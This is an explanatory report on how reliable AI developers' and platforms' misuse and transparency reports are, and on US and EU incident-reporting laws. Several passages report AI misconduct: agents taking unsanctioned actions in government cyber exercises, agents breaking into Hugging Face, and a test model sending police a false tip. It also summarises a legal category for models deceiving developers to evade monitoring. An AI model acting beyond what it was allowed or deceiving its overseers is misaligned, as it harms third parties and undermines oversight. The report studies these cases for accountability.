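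Meta now also develops AI models, and the August report has a section on their misuse. Over about a month, Meta analysed prompts that its software had flagged as possible hacking. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of software flaws, and only 1% involved evading detection. Meta concluded that most of these users were still preparing attacks. But software that is good at recognising requests for exploits would produce a similar pattern even if users were doing many other things. Meta warned that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look". The percentages also don't show what share of the people using Meta's AI are hackers.

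Meta's enforcement reports include a better measure, called prevalence. Meta samples what people view and estimates how much of it breaks the rules, so the figure includes material that its detection software missed. Prevalence still depends on how reviewers label the sample. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures.

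Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company regularly released collections of posts from state-linked accounts it had caught, which let outsiders examine the evidence themselves. In early 2023, it also ended free access to the interface that researchers used to collect posts, and many studies stopped, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023). A new owner could end the voluntary releases, but the company, now called X, still files the reports that European law requires.

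### The report Facebook held back

On 18 August 2021, Facebook published a list of the posts, pages, links and websites that the most Americans had seen in their feeds during the second quarter. *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It’s Rife With Disinformation* (Bond, 2021) reported that the company was responding to claims that inflammatory and misleading posts dominated its platform. The list appeared to be the first report of its kind.

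Two days later, the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared a report for the first quarter too, and that executives had debated whether to publish it. The most viewed link that quarter was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have been involved in a doctor's death, according to Michigan Public (2021). Facebook then admitted withholding the report and released it. A spokesman said the company had held it back because there were "key fixes to the system we wanted to make". Hendrix (2021) republished the report's text in *Document*.

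The first edition of a report may well need fixing, but Facebook could have published a corrected version alongside the second-quarter report. It released the original only after a newspaper had exposed it. The case shows that a company can be selective even when its report is a ranking with a fixed format, because it can choose which quarter to start with. One case isn't enough to tell how often companies do this.

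The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Suppose one website's links reach 60 people once each, while another's reach 20 people five times each. The first site ranks higher by people reached, but the second ranks higher by views, with 100 to the first site's 60. Facebook ranked sites by a measure similar to the number of people reached. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used a panel of 1,315 people to estimate views, and found that many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news. The panel was tiny compared with Facebook's audience, but it gave outsiders a check that did not rely on the company's figures.

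Facebook also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that ranked posts by likes, comments and other interactions. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) cites reporting that the company tried to play down CrowdTangle data in which ultra-conservative commentators did best. Meta closed the tool in August 2024.

Meta still publishes the list of widely viewed content. In the last quarter of 2025, the top 20 websites together accounted for about 0.3% of all views in the feed, so even an accurate list leaves out nearly everything people saw.

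### When companies restrain themselves

The platforms' voluntary reports were part of a broader attempt at self-regulation. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) compared social media with older industries, including films, video games and airline booking systems. They concluded that self-regulation works best when companies can afford it and expect the government to step in otherwise. If restraint would cost them too much, companies prefer to lobby or go to court.

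Film producers, for example, largely ignored their trade association's guidelines in the 1920s. The association adopted a stricter code in 1930 but enforced it loosely until a Catholic group threatened to call for boycotts. Cusumano and colleagues also found that companies did better when they acted together, which fits Maxwell and colleagues' point about coordination.

Social media companies cooperated most readily against terrorist propaganda and child abuse material, where governments were threatening to act and nearly everyone agreed that the material should be banned. They had more trouble cooperating on hate speech, which people define differently. AI developers may similarly find it easier to agree on reporting attempts to make biological weapons than on reporting political propaganda.

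Cusumano and colleagues call their sample small and exploratory, and some of their evidence comes from the companies. They cite Facebook's figure that its software found more than 99% of the terrorist content the company removed, but Facebook could have reported such a figure while missing half of the terrorist content on its platform. If there were 1,000 terrorist posts and Facebook removed 500, including 496 that its software had found, the figure would be 99.2%.

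Their argument is also more useful for explaining why companies act than for judging whether company reports are informative. A company that expects regulation has strong reasons both to improve and to publish figures that make it look as though it already has.

### Germany's complaint counts

Germany was early in making platforms publish figures. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. As Taylor Wessing's *Enforcing the German Network Enforcement Act* explains, social networks that received more than 100 complaints a year about unlawful content had to report every six months on how they handled those complaints.

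In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its first report. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) says Facebook gave incomplete information on the number of complaints. According to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019), the office also found gaps in Facebook's disclosures about language skills. Facebook said it would appeal.

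Facebook's users could complain through its ordinary reporting tool or through a separate form for the German law, and the company had counted only complaints made through the form. Suppose two networks each receive 100,000 complaints about unlawful posts. If one reports them all and the other reports only the 1,000 made through a separate form, the second seems to have a hundredth of the problem.

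The office could discover this because anyone with a Facebook account could see both ways to complain. An official has no comparable way to check which accounts an AI developer's software has flagged.

Enforcement was otherwise light. According to a statement to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings under the Act by the end of May 2020 but had imposed only one fine, which was not yet final. The maximum fine was €50 million. Of the 583 proceedings the office had closed, 578 concerned how networks managed complaints.

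### The EU disinformation code

The European Union began with voluntary pledges. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, promising to act against fake accounts and report on their progress. The signatories could largely choose what to report, and in 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that it lacked common indicators for judging them. A stronger version in 2022 contained 44 commitments and specified data that signatories should report. Twitter left the code in May 2023.

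Since July 2025, the code has had a formal place under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signing is still voluntary. But the Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits, and if a platform has signed the code, the auditors also check whether it keeps its commitments.

Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) illustrates the common format. For each commitment, the company lists the measures it has signed up to and says whether it has put anything new into practice. Under a commitment to maintain a shared website for these reports, for example, Meta answered "Yes" and wrote that it had helped pay for the site. The format makes it easy to find two companies' answers to the same question. But companies can sign up to different measures, and a "yes" doesn't show how well a measure works.

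### A database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act requires much more detail. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the required contents, including the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law the user broke, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

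Platforms separately publish reports with their own totals. Researchers can therefore add up the individual records and see whether they match.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. X submitted about 466,000 records, although it claimed 2.05 million actions over a shorter period in its report. It marked every record as involving no automation, but reported that software had been involved in 74% of its actions against accounts. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated.

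Some of the errors looked innocent. Snapchat credited a few hundred records to "trusted flaggers", a legal status that no organisation held yet, probably because Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name. The database's design also caused problems. Platforms often restrict a whole account, but the form had no option for accounts, so many chose "other". The field for the content's language was optional, and no platform filled it in.

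*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) re-examined the database to see whether platforms had fixed these problems before a major election. They had not, according to a later summary in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The platforms' summary reports had a different weakness, as many did not clearly explain how the platforms had calculated their statistics (*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, 2025).

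The Commission then introduced compulsory templates for the summary reports. The first reports to use them cover the second half of 2025, and Trujillo and colleagues compared them with 630 million database records from the same eight platforms. This table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules, and its two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
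|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Misfiled records can't explain most of Snapchat's gap. The company recorded 1.76 million actions in the database as responses to complaints about illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report. Even if Snapchat had taken all 1.76 million on its own initiative, the database total for own-initiative actions would rise to only 2.45 million, about an eighth of the total in its report.

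X's report and its database records differed so much that Trujillo and colleagues suspect separate teams prepared them. The report was detailed and mostly consistent, but the database records covered only illegal content, nearly all of it labelled as synthetic media, and typically arrived a month after the moderation decision.

### Which numbers became comparable

The templates gave every platform the same reporting period and categories in machine-readable files, so one set of programs could check all eight platforms. The individual records also helped, because outsiders can't check a total without the records behind it.

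Platforms used the same template to report how much of their moderation was automated, but they seem to have drawn the line between full and partial automation differently. YouTube's database records and its report gave almost the same number of advertisements it had acted against, but very different figures for how often automation was involved.

The platforms also had to report how accurate their software was. One measure is recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the software catches, which corresponds to the detection rate for AI misuse. Facebook reported 52% and X nearly 99%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Differences in software quality are unlikely to explain such large gaps, so the companies probably calculated recall differently.

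YouTube also reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content, but software can be that accurate and still miss almost every video that breaks the rules. If 10,800 of a million videos break the rules, and the software catches 16 of them and wrongly flags three others, it is right about 98.9% of the videos because nearly all of them follow the rules, but it misses 99.85% of those that don't.

Under the template, platforms were to report accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram did so, X covered seven languages, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content, so a stricter deadline would not have produced its figures.

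Even the user counts, an obvious denominator for the other figures, were unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google, YouTube's owner, blamed a lack of precise guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of every file before publication. A check would catch a wrong language code or a missing total, but it couldn't show whether a platform had counted the right things. Their own comparison couldn't show this either, because both sets of figures come from the platforms. Facebook's close match is good evidence that it counts its actions consistently, but it doesn't show how much harmful content Facebook missed or whether Facebook left some actions out of both sets.

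Companies can also use compulsory reports to answer requests for voluntary ones. When Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked for more data on account restrictions, Meta pointed to its European reports and declared the request complete. Those reports break the data down by EU member state, so they don't cover users in Brazil or India.

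## What outsiders can infer from the reports

Researchers in Europe can compare a platform's totals with its individual records. People who study misuse of AI mostly have only the cases that developers chose to publish, and the number of those depends on three quantities:

published cases = actual misuse × detection rate × share published

Actual misuse is the number of operations that misused the developer's models over some period. The detection rate is the share of these operations that the developer noticed, and the share published is the fraction of noticed operations that it wrote up. Multiplying the three gives the number of published cases, which is normally all that outsiders see. For example, a hypothetical developer might publish five cases in one year and 20 in the next.

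| | Actual operations | Detection rate | Share published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Year 2, if misuse stayed the same | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2, if misuse quadrupled | 4,000 | 5% | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, if misuse halved | 500 | 20% | 20% | 20 |

Outsiders can infer more from the count if they know something about how detection and publication changed. The count quadrupled. If they have good reason to think that better detection and freer publication could at most have doubled it, they can infer that misuse at least doubled.

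The same multiplication distorts the mix of cases. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident reaches a public database only if someone recognises that AI was involved, someone keeps a record, and the record reaches a person who reports it. Biases at these three stages multiply, so if a dramatic hack is twice as likely as a slow fraud to get through each stage, it is eight times as likely to reach the database. Frauds could then be eight times as common as hacks but appear equally common in the data.

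### What a single report can support

One well-documented case is enough to show that a technique exists. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. If the account is accurate, attackers can automate this work, regardless of how many groups are doing it.

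A case can also show that a safeguard failed at least once, since the group used Claude for this work before Anthropic stopped it. OpenAI wrote that its models had refused to produce personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Readers can infer from this that the safeguard worked at least once, but not how often it fails.

Published cases also give a lower bound on misuse. If a developer describes 20 separate operations and identified them correctly, it had at least 20. Readers can easily overcount, though, because OpenAI republishes some cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), for example, first appeared as part of the October 2025 report, so anyone who counted both would count the same fraud networks twice.

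A lower bound matters most when even one case is serious. A single credible attempt to make a biological weapon might justify a new rule, but one additional romance scam would not.

Published cases can't show how common misuse is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is plenty of evidence that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often they do so or how much harm results. More case studies chosen in the same way wouldn't provide that data.

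The reports are also a poor guide to trends. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, claimed that Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts "reveals a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks". But Anthropic selected those accounts from the ones it had banned, so they can't show how many attacks there were. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but someone who sees only the headline may take it as independent confirmation of a trend.

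A developer can only report misuse that it knows about, so its reports can't show what share of misuse it catches. Every case in them would be one it had detected even if it missed 999 out of every 1,000. Experts can also read too much into the reports. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel rightly wrote that Anthropic's September report gives clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. But he also found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the misuse it described, and wrote that the risks "remain manageable".

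Rankings of developers are just as unreliable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed failures involving AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its data, and that none of its counts measures a vendor's risk. The same applies to reports of misuse. Suppose one developer has 100 harmful operations, notices 50 and publishes 10, while another has 1,000, notices 50 and publishes 2. The second publishes fewer cases even though it has ten times as much misuse.

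The absence of a case also doesn't show that a harm isn't happening. Suppose 100 operations use a model for some kind of fraud, and each has a 0.5% chance of ending up in a report, as in year 1 of the earlier example. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them appears is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. But if the developer noticed half of all operations and published half of what it noticed, the probability that even ten operations all went unreported would be only about 6%. A lack of reported cases is therefore informative only when a developer is known to search hard for that harm and publish freely.

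### Comparing two developers' lists

Outsiders could try to estimate how much misuse occurs by adapting a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one developer identifies 20 malicious actors and another identifies 15, with three actors on both lists. The second developer found three of the first one's 20, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the actors, the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which here is 20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100. The two developers found 32 different actors between them, so they would have missed 68.

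Because the overlap is only three actors, chance affects the estimate a lot. The estimate would be 150 with two actors in common and 60 with five.

A bigger problem is that the method requires each developer to find actors independently, but developers share tips. Suppose the first developer tells the second about three actors that the second would have missed. The second now has 18 on its list, six of them shared, and the estimate falls to 20 × 18 ÷ 6 = 60. The estimated number of actors that neither developer has found drops from 68 to 28, although nobody has found a new one.

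This kind of sharing is good for security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of scammers in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then passed further information to other companies and the authorities. If every report included the source of its lead, as this one did, outsiders could leave the shared cases out of the calculation.

Careless attackers cause a similar error even when the developers share nothing, because both catch them easily. If 40 of 200 attackers are careless, and each developer catches 40% of the careless ones and 2.5% of the others, each would find 20 attackers on average. Both would find about 6.5 of the same attackers, so the estimate would be about 62 instead of 200.

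Other problems push the estimate up. An actor who uses only Claude can't appear on OpenAI's list, so the overlap may be small even if both companies detect misuse well. Companies also give the same group different names, which can hide a match. Missing one of the three matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

An outsider who has only the published reports can't tell which of these errors is largest. The overlap may help investigators who can compare account records and the sources of their leads, but lawmakers shouldn't base a law on a total calculated from public case studies.

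### When someone else saw the same attack

Outside evidence can do more to establish what happened in a particular case. On 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's September report, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign against people using Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues. It attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hacking group that Anthropic also mentioned.

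The two accounts match in several unusual details. In both, the hackers compromised companies or systems that run guest Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic and offered the guests fake software updates containing malware. They also tricked people into approving sign-ins to Microsoft accounts. Both companies described malware that stopped a victim's security software from updating. Microsoft found a program named "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic listed one named "CloudSyncSvc". The companies were very probably describing the same operation.

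Defenders can check much of Microsoft's account. Microsoft published 12 indicators of compromise and the date it first saw each, the earliest being 27 February. It also credited ReliaQuest, another security company, with reporting part of the campaign on 23 July.

But Microsoft and Anthropic's agreement that Midnight Blizzard was responsible isn't fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, and Anthropic had Microsoft's account available when it published its own. Anthropic also described its attribution as "consistent with public reporting", so the two attributions shouldn't count as separate identifications.

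Microsoft also confirmed less about the use of AI than about the attacks themselves. It had observed the hackers using AI in "a significant portion of these operations", but didn't say which model did what. One malicious script had such detailed comments that Microsoft suspected an AI tool had helped to write it, though several models could have done this. A reader can be confident about the hotel attacks and fairly confident that the hackers used AI, but the evidence for how much Claude contributed still comes only from Anthropic.

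Microsoft's account also doesn't cover Anthropic's claims that the hackers stole a software kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Corroboration of the hotel attacks makes these claims somewhat more believable, because it shows that Anthropic was tracking a real and capable group, but it is not evidence of either theft.

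A shared technical trace, such as an email address, can connect a developer's account records to an attack more directly than similar methods can, because two groups are much less likely to share one by coincidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT users whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

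Outsiders can also start with harms that other people have documented and see which ones a company left out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar study could collect court cases in which someone used a developer's chatbot to commit a crime, then calculate what share of them the developer's threat reports covered.

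That study would still not explain the other 48. The developer might have missed them or decided not to publish them. The collection would also be incomplete, since *Whose Risks Count?* notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. The paper's own sample left out privately owned companies, although it linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

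### Reading the date and the format

Developers choose when to publish, so outsiders sometimes look for motives in the dates. OpenAI's report on Chinese posts about data centres came out on 10 June 2026. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) covered the industry's suspicions. The week before the report, the congressman Brett Guthrie asked the government for a briefing on Chinese influence in the data centre debate, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The Next Web (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI".

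OpenAI probably had some choice about when to publish, because the accounts had generated their posts the previous winter. But almost any date that spring would have looked convenient, because the dispute was already in the news in May, when the interior secretary claimed that foreign money was funding some of the opposition.

A more systematic test would compare many publication dates with a list of model launches, votes and hearings, but it could easily mislead. Suppose there are ten such events in a year, and a report counts as suspicious if it appears within a week of one. If these 15-day windows don't overlap, they cover 150 days, or 41% of the year. A company that published four reports on random dates would have an 88% chance of at least one suspicious date. There would be only a 3% chance that all four dates would be suspicious, so that result would be worth investigating. But it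 would mean little if the researcher had chosen the events after seeing the report dates.

Outsiders also can't always tell from the dates why two publications coincided. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that Anthropic's September report, which had a section on Chinese distillation, came out in the same week as the American agencies' advisory on the subject. Anthropic may have waited for the agencies, the agencies may have waited for Anthropic, or both may have happened to finish at about the same time.

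Wrong dates can reverse the apparent order of events. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a case page republished from the June report, is dated 1 June. A researcher who relied on that date would place OpenAI's findings before the Axios article and might conclude that the findings prompted the article. OpenAI's page on the October 2025 scam cases is also dated the first of the month, so these dates probably indicate only the month.

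Outsiders would learn more by comparing how long a company waits before publishing different kinds of cases. If it usually published after two months but held politically useful cases until a vote was near, routine would be a hard way to explain the delay. This comparison requires knowing when the company disrupted each operation, and the reports don't always give that date. OpenAI dated its action against the Cambodian scammers only to "earlier this year", and Anthropic gave a single range, from December 2025 to August 2026, for all the cases in its September report.

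Changes in format cause similar problems for anyone counting reports. OpenAI's June 2025 report covered ten operations, whereas its three reports of 31 July, 25 August and 8 October 2026 covered four in total. That is an increase from one to three in publications but a fall from ten to four in operations.

In August, OpenAI dropped the phrases "democratic AI" and "common-sense rules" from its introduction, and it filed the October report under "Safety" instead of "Global Affairs". The policy team may have become less involved, or someone may have updated a standard introduction and reorganised the website. The first explanation would look more likely if the old phrases returned whenever Congress was considering a bill.

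### Tests that count every attempt

Government evaluations avoid the missing-denominator problem because the testers know how many runs they made. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents through 122 cybersecurity exercises. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, so about 8% of runs contained at least one.

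Those figures allow a comparison that threat reports don't. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. But one run can contain several actions, so the 17 aren't independent failures. The institute had also deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. The results can't be used to rank the companies on misuse, because these were control incidents.

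The US Government Accountability Office found in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced information that could help someone plan an attack.

Tests show how models respond to attempted misuse, and threat reports show that people do attempt it. Neither shows how often they try. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 1,000 attempts lead to 100 successes and 100,000 lead to 10,000. Random samples of ordinary use, which a law could require, would help outsiders estimate the number of attempts.

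Lemieux and Abouzeid also discuss what goes unreported, which criminologists call the "dark figure" of crime. Their 18 incidents are all control incidents and exclude misuse directed by people, but developers control the records, labels and timing for both kinds of incident.

In several cases, a later or wider search turned up more than the first. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity evaluations missed one of four incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that a later analysis recovered. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public records to move the date of the earliest known activity by such agents back from May 2026 to March, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it reported.

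A second search puts an upper limit on the share of incidents the first one caught. If Anthropic's first scan found three incidents and the next found a fourth, the first caught at most 75% of them, since both scans may have missed others. A developer could set a similar limit for its misuse detection by running its newest software over old conversations and counting the operations it missed the first time. Outsiders can run a second search only when the evidence is public, as it was for Transluce.

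### A checklist applied to one case

One of the two cases in OpenAI's June 2026 report, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon," has most of the features that make these reports hard to interpret. OpenAI believed the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The operators posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips about electricity bills.

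| Question | What is known about the case | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a denominator? | OpenAI gave neither the number of accounts nor a total for similar operations | Nothing about how common such campaigns are |
| Can outsiders check it? | They can see some of the posts on X, but not the prompts or account records | The posts are easier to confirm than who the operators were |
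| Has anyone else found it? | A Clemson researcher told NPR "We haven't found much" Chinese activity on the subject | Any campaign was probably small, but this one lacks separate confirmation |
| What did AI add? | Text, images and code to automate logins | AI helped, but nobody has measured the uplift |
| Did a safeguard fail? | The operators used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on China | It failed at least once |
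| Does the company have a stake? | OpenAI needs data centres | Claims that the campaign mattered need more support than admissions that it didn't |
| Does the date mean anything? | The report appeared during a political dispute, months after the posts | Perhaps, but one date is weak evidence |

OpenAI's assessment of the campaign's impact is more credible than its stake in the subject might suggest. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said the debate already existed and he had seen no sign of the operation succeeding. CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* called OpenAI "not a neutral party" but noted that it hadn't claimed foreign propaganda was driving the opposition. A company trying to discredit its critics would have had reason to make that claim.

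The report prints only one Breakout Scale rating, Category 1, which appears after the second case, on tariffs. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, so OpenAI presumably rated "Data Center Bandwagon" at 2. A reader who applied the printed rating to both campaigns would probably place "Data Center Bandwagon" one category too low.

Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims of foreign meddling in the debate. The case supports the claim that people probably based in China tried to meddle, but not the much larger claim that China created the opposition to data centres. NPR reported that this opposition was widespread, with 71% of Americans in a Gallup poll against building data centres in their communities. Not all foreign posts on the subject come from China. Axios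 found that "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that repeatedly criticised data centres, was run from Bangladesh.

However, an official can't conclude that China's efforts are small. OpenAI noted that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI can't see what operators generate with these models, so a much larger campaign could use them without appearing in OpenAI's account records.

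## What current laws require developers to report

Officials who can't learn enough from voluntary reports can make some reporting compulsory. California has required some reporting since January 2026, New York and Illinois will require it from 1 January 2027, and the European Union requires it for the most capable models. But lawmakers wrote these rules with disasters in mind, and the rules would have covered very little of what developers put in their threat reports.

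### Three states, one definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These "frontier developers" must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about any critical safety incident. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

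- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The deception category leaves out behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

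A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion with no meaningful human oversight.

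Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) points out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Their laws differ mainly in deadlines and penalties, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
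| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

California requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but according to the law firm O'Melveny, the penalties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

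California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company still debating whether an event qualifies could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) leaves less room for this argument, because its 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

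Neither reporting deadline starts to run if the developer doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, the two months before Anthropic noticed it would not have counted towards California's deadline.

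A California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act, so the public can't obtain them. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The official account of a serious incident could therefore be less detailed than OpenAI's voluntary account of a sham think tank. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, but it stops outside researchers from checking what they wrote.

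Large developers in California must also send OES summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries give officials some information about systems they might otherwise not know about. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

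All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a threat report if, for example, a developer falsely claimed that its safeguards had stopped someone from making a biological weapon. It wouldn't apply to a false count of propaganda accounts, which falls outside the laws' definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer can also comply with the ban by publishing nothing.

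### Three misuse cases under California's definition

Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, before the California law took effect, but the law would almost certainly not have required it to report the case anyway. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and did not estimate the losses. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which probably counts as meaningful human oversight. The hackers deceived Claude, whereas the law covers a model that deceives its developer.

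The data theft in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes closer to qualifying. The thieves reached tens of millions of an airline's passenger records, and the law counts intangible property as property. If there were 20 million records, the theft would have to cause more than $50 of damage per record to pass $1 billion. A court would also have to decide whether people lose property when their data is copied. Even then, the theft would qualify only if Claude had carried it out with no meaningful human oversight.

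The Russian campaign behind the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI described in August 2026, is far from meeting the law's reporting requirement. Nobody was hurt, and writing misleading posts isn't among the kinds of conduct the law lists.

The reporting requirements also largely exclude other common subjects of threat reports. Distillation isn't covered because it copies a model's answers rather than its weights, and even the theft of weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Biological misuse comes closest to being covered because the law names biological weapons, but a developer that catches someone trying to build one doesn't have to report the attempt if no harm follows.

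The 24-hour deadline applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk. Even when the risk is imminent, a user's plan for a shooting, as in Tumbler Ridge, is covered only if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

A typical threat report would therefore contain nothing that California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to report. A high threshold makes some sense, because an emergency office that received a notice about every romance scam would have trouble finding the important notices. OES told Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, that the state never meant companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents under SB 53. But a threshold of 50 casualties excludes far more than romance scams. Officials would usually hear about an event that large without a special law, although they might not learn that AI had contributed.

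### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents. Reports must go "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

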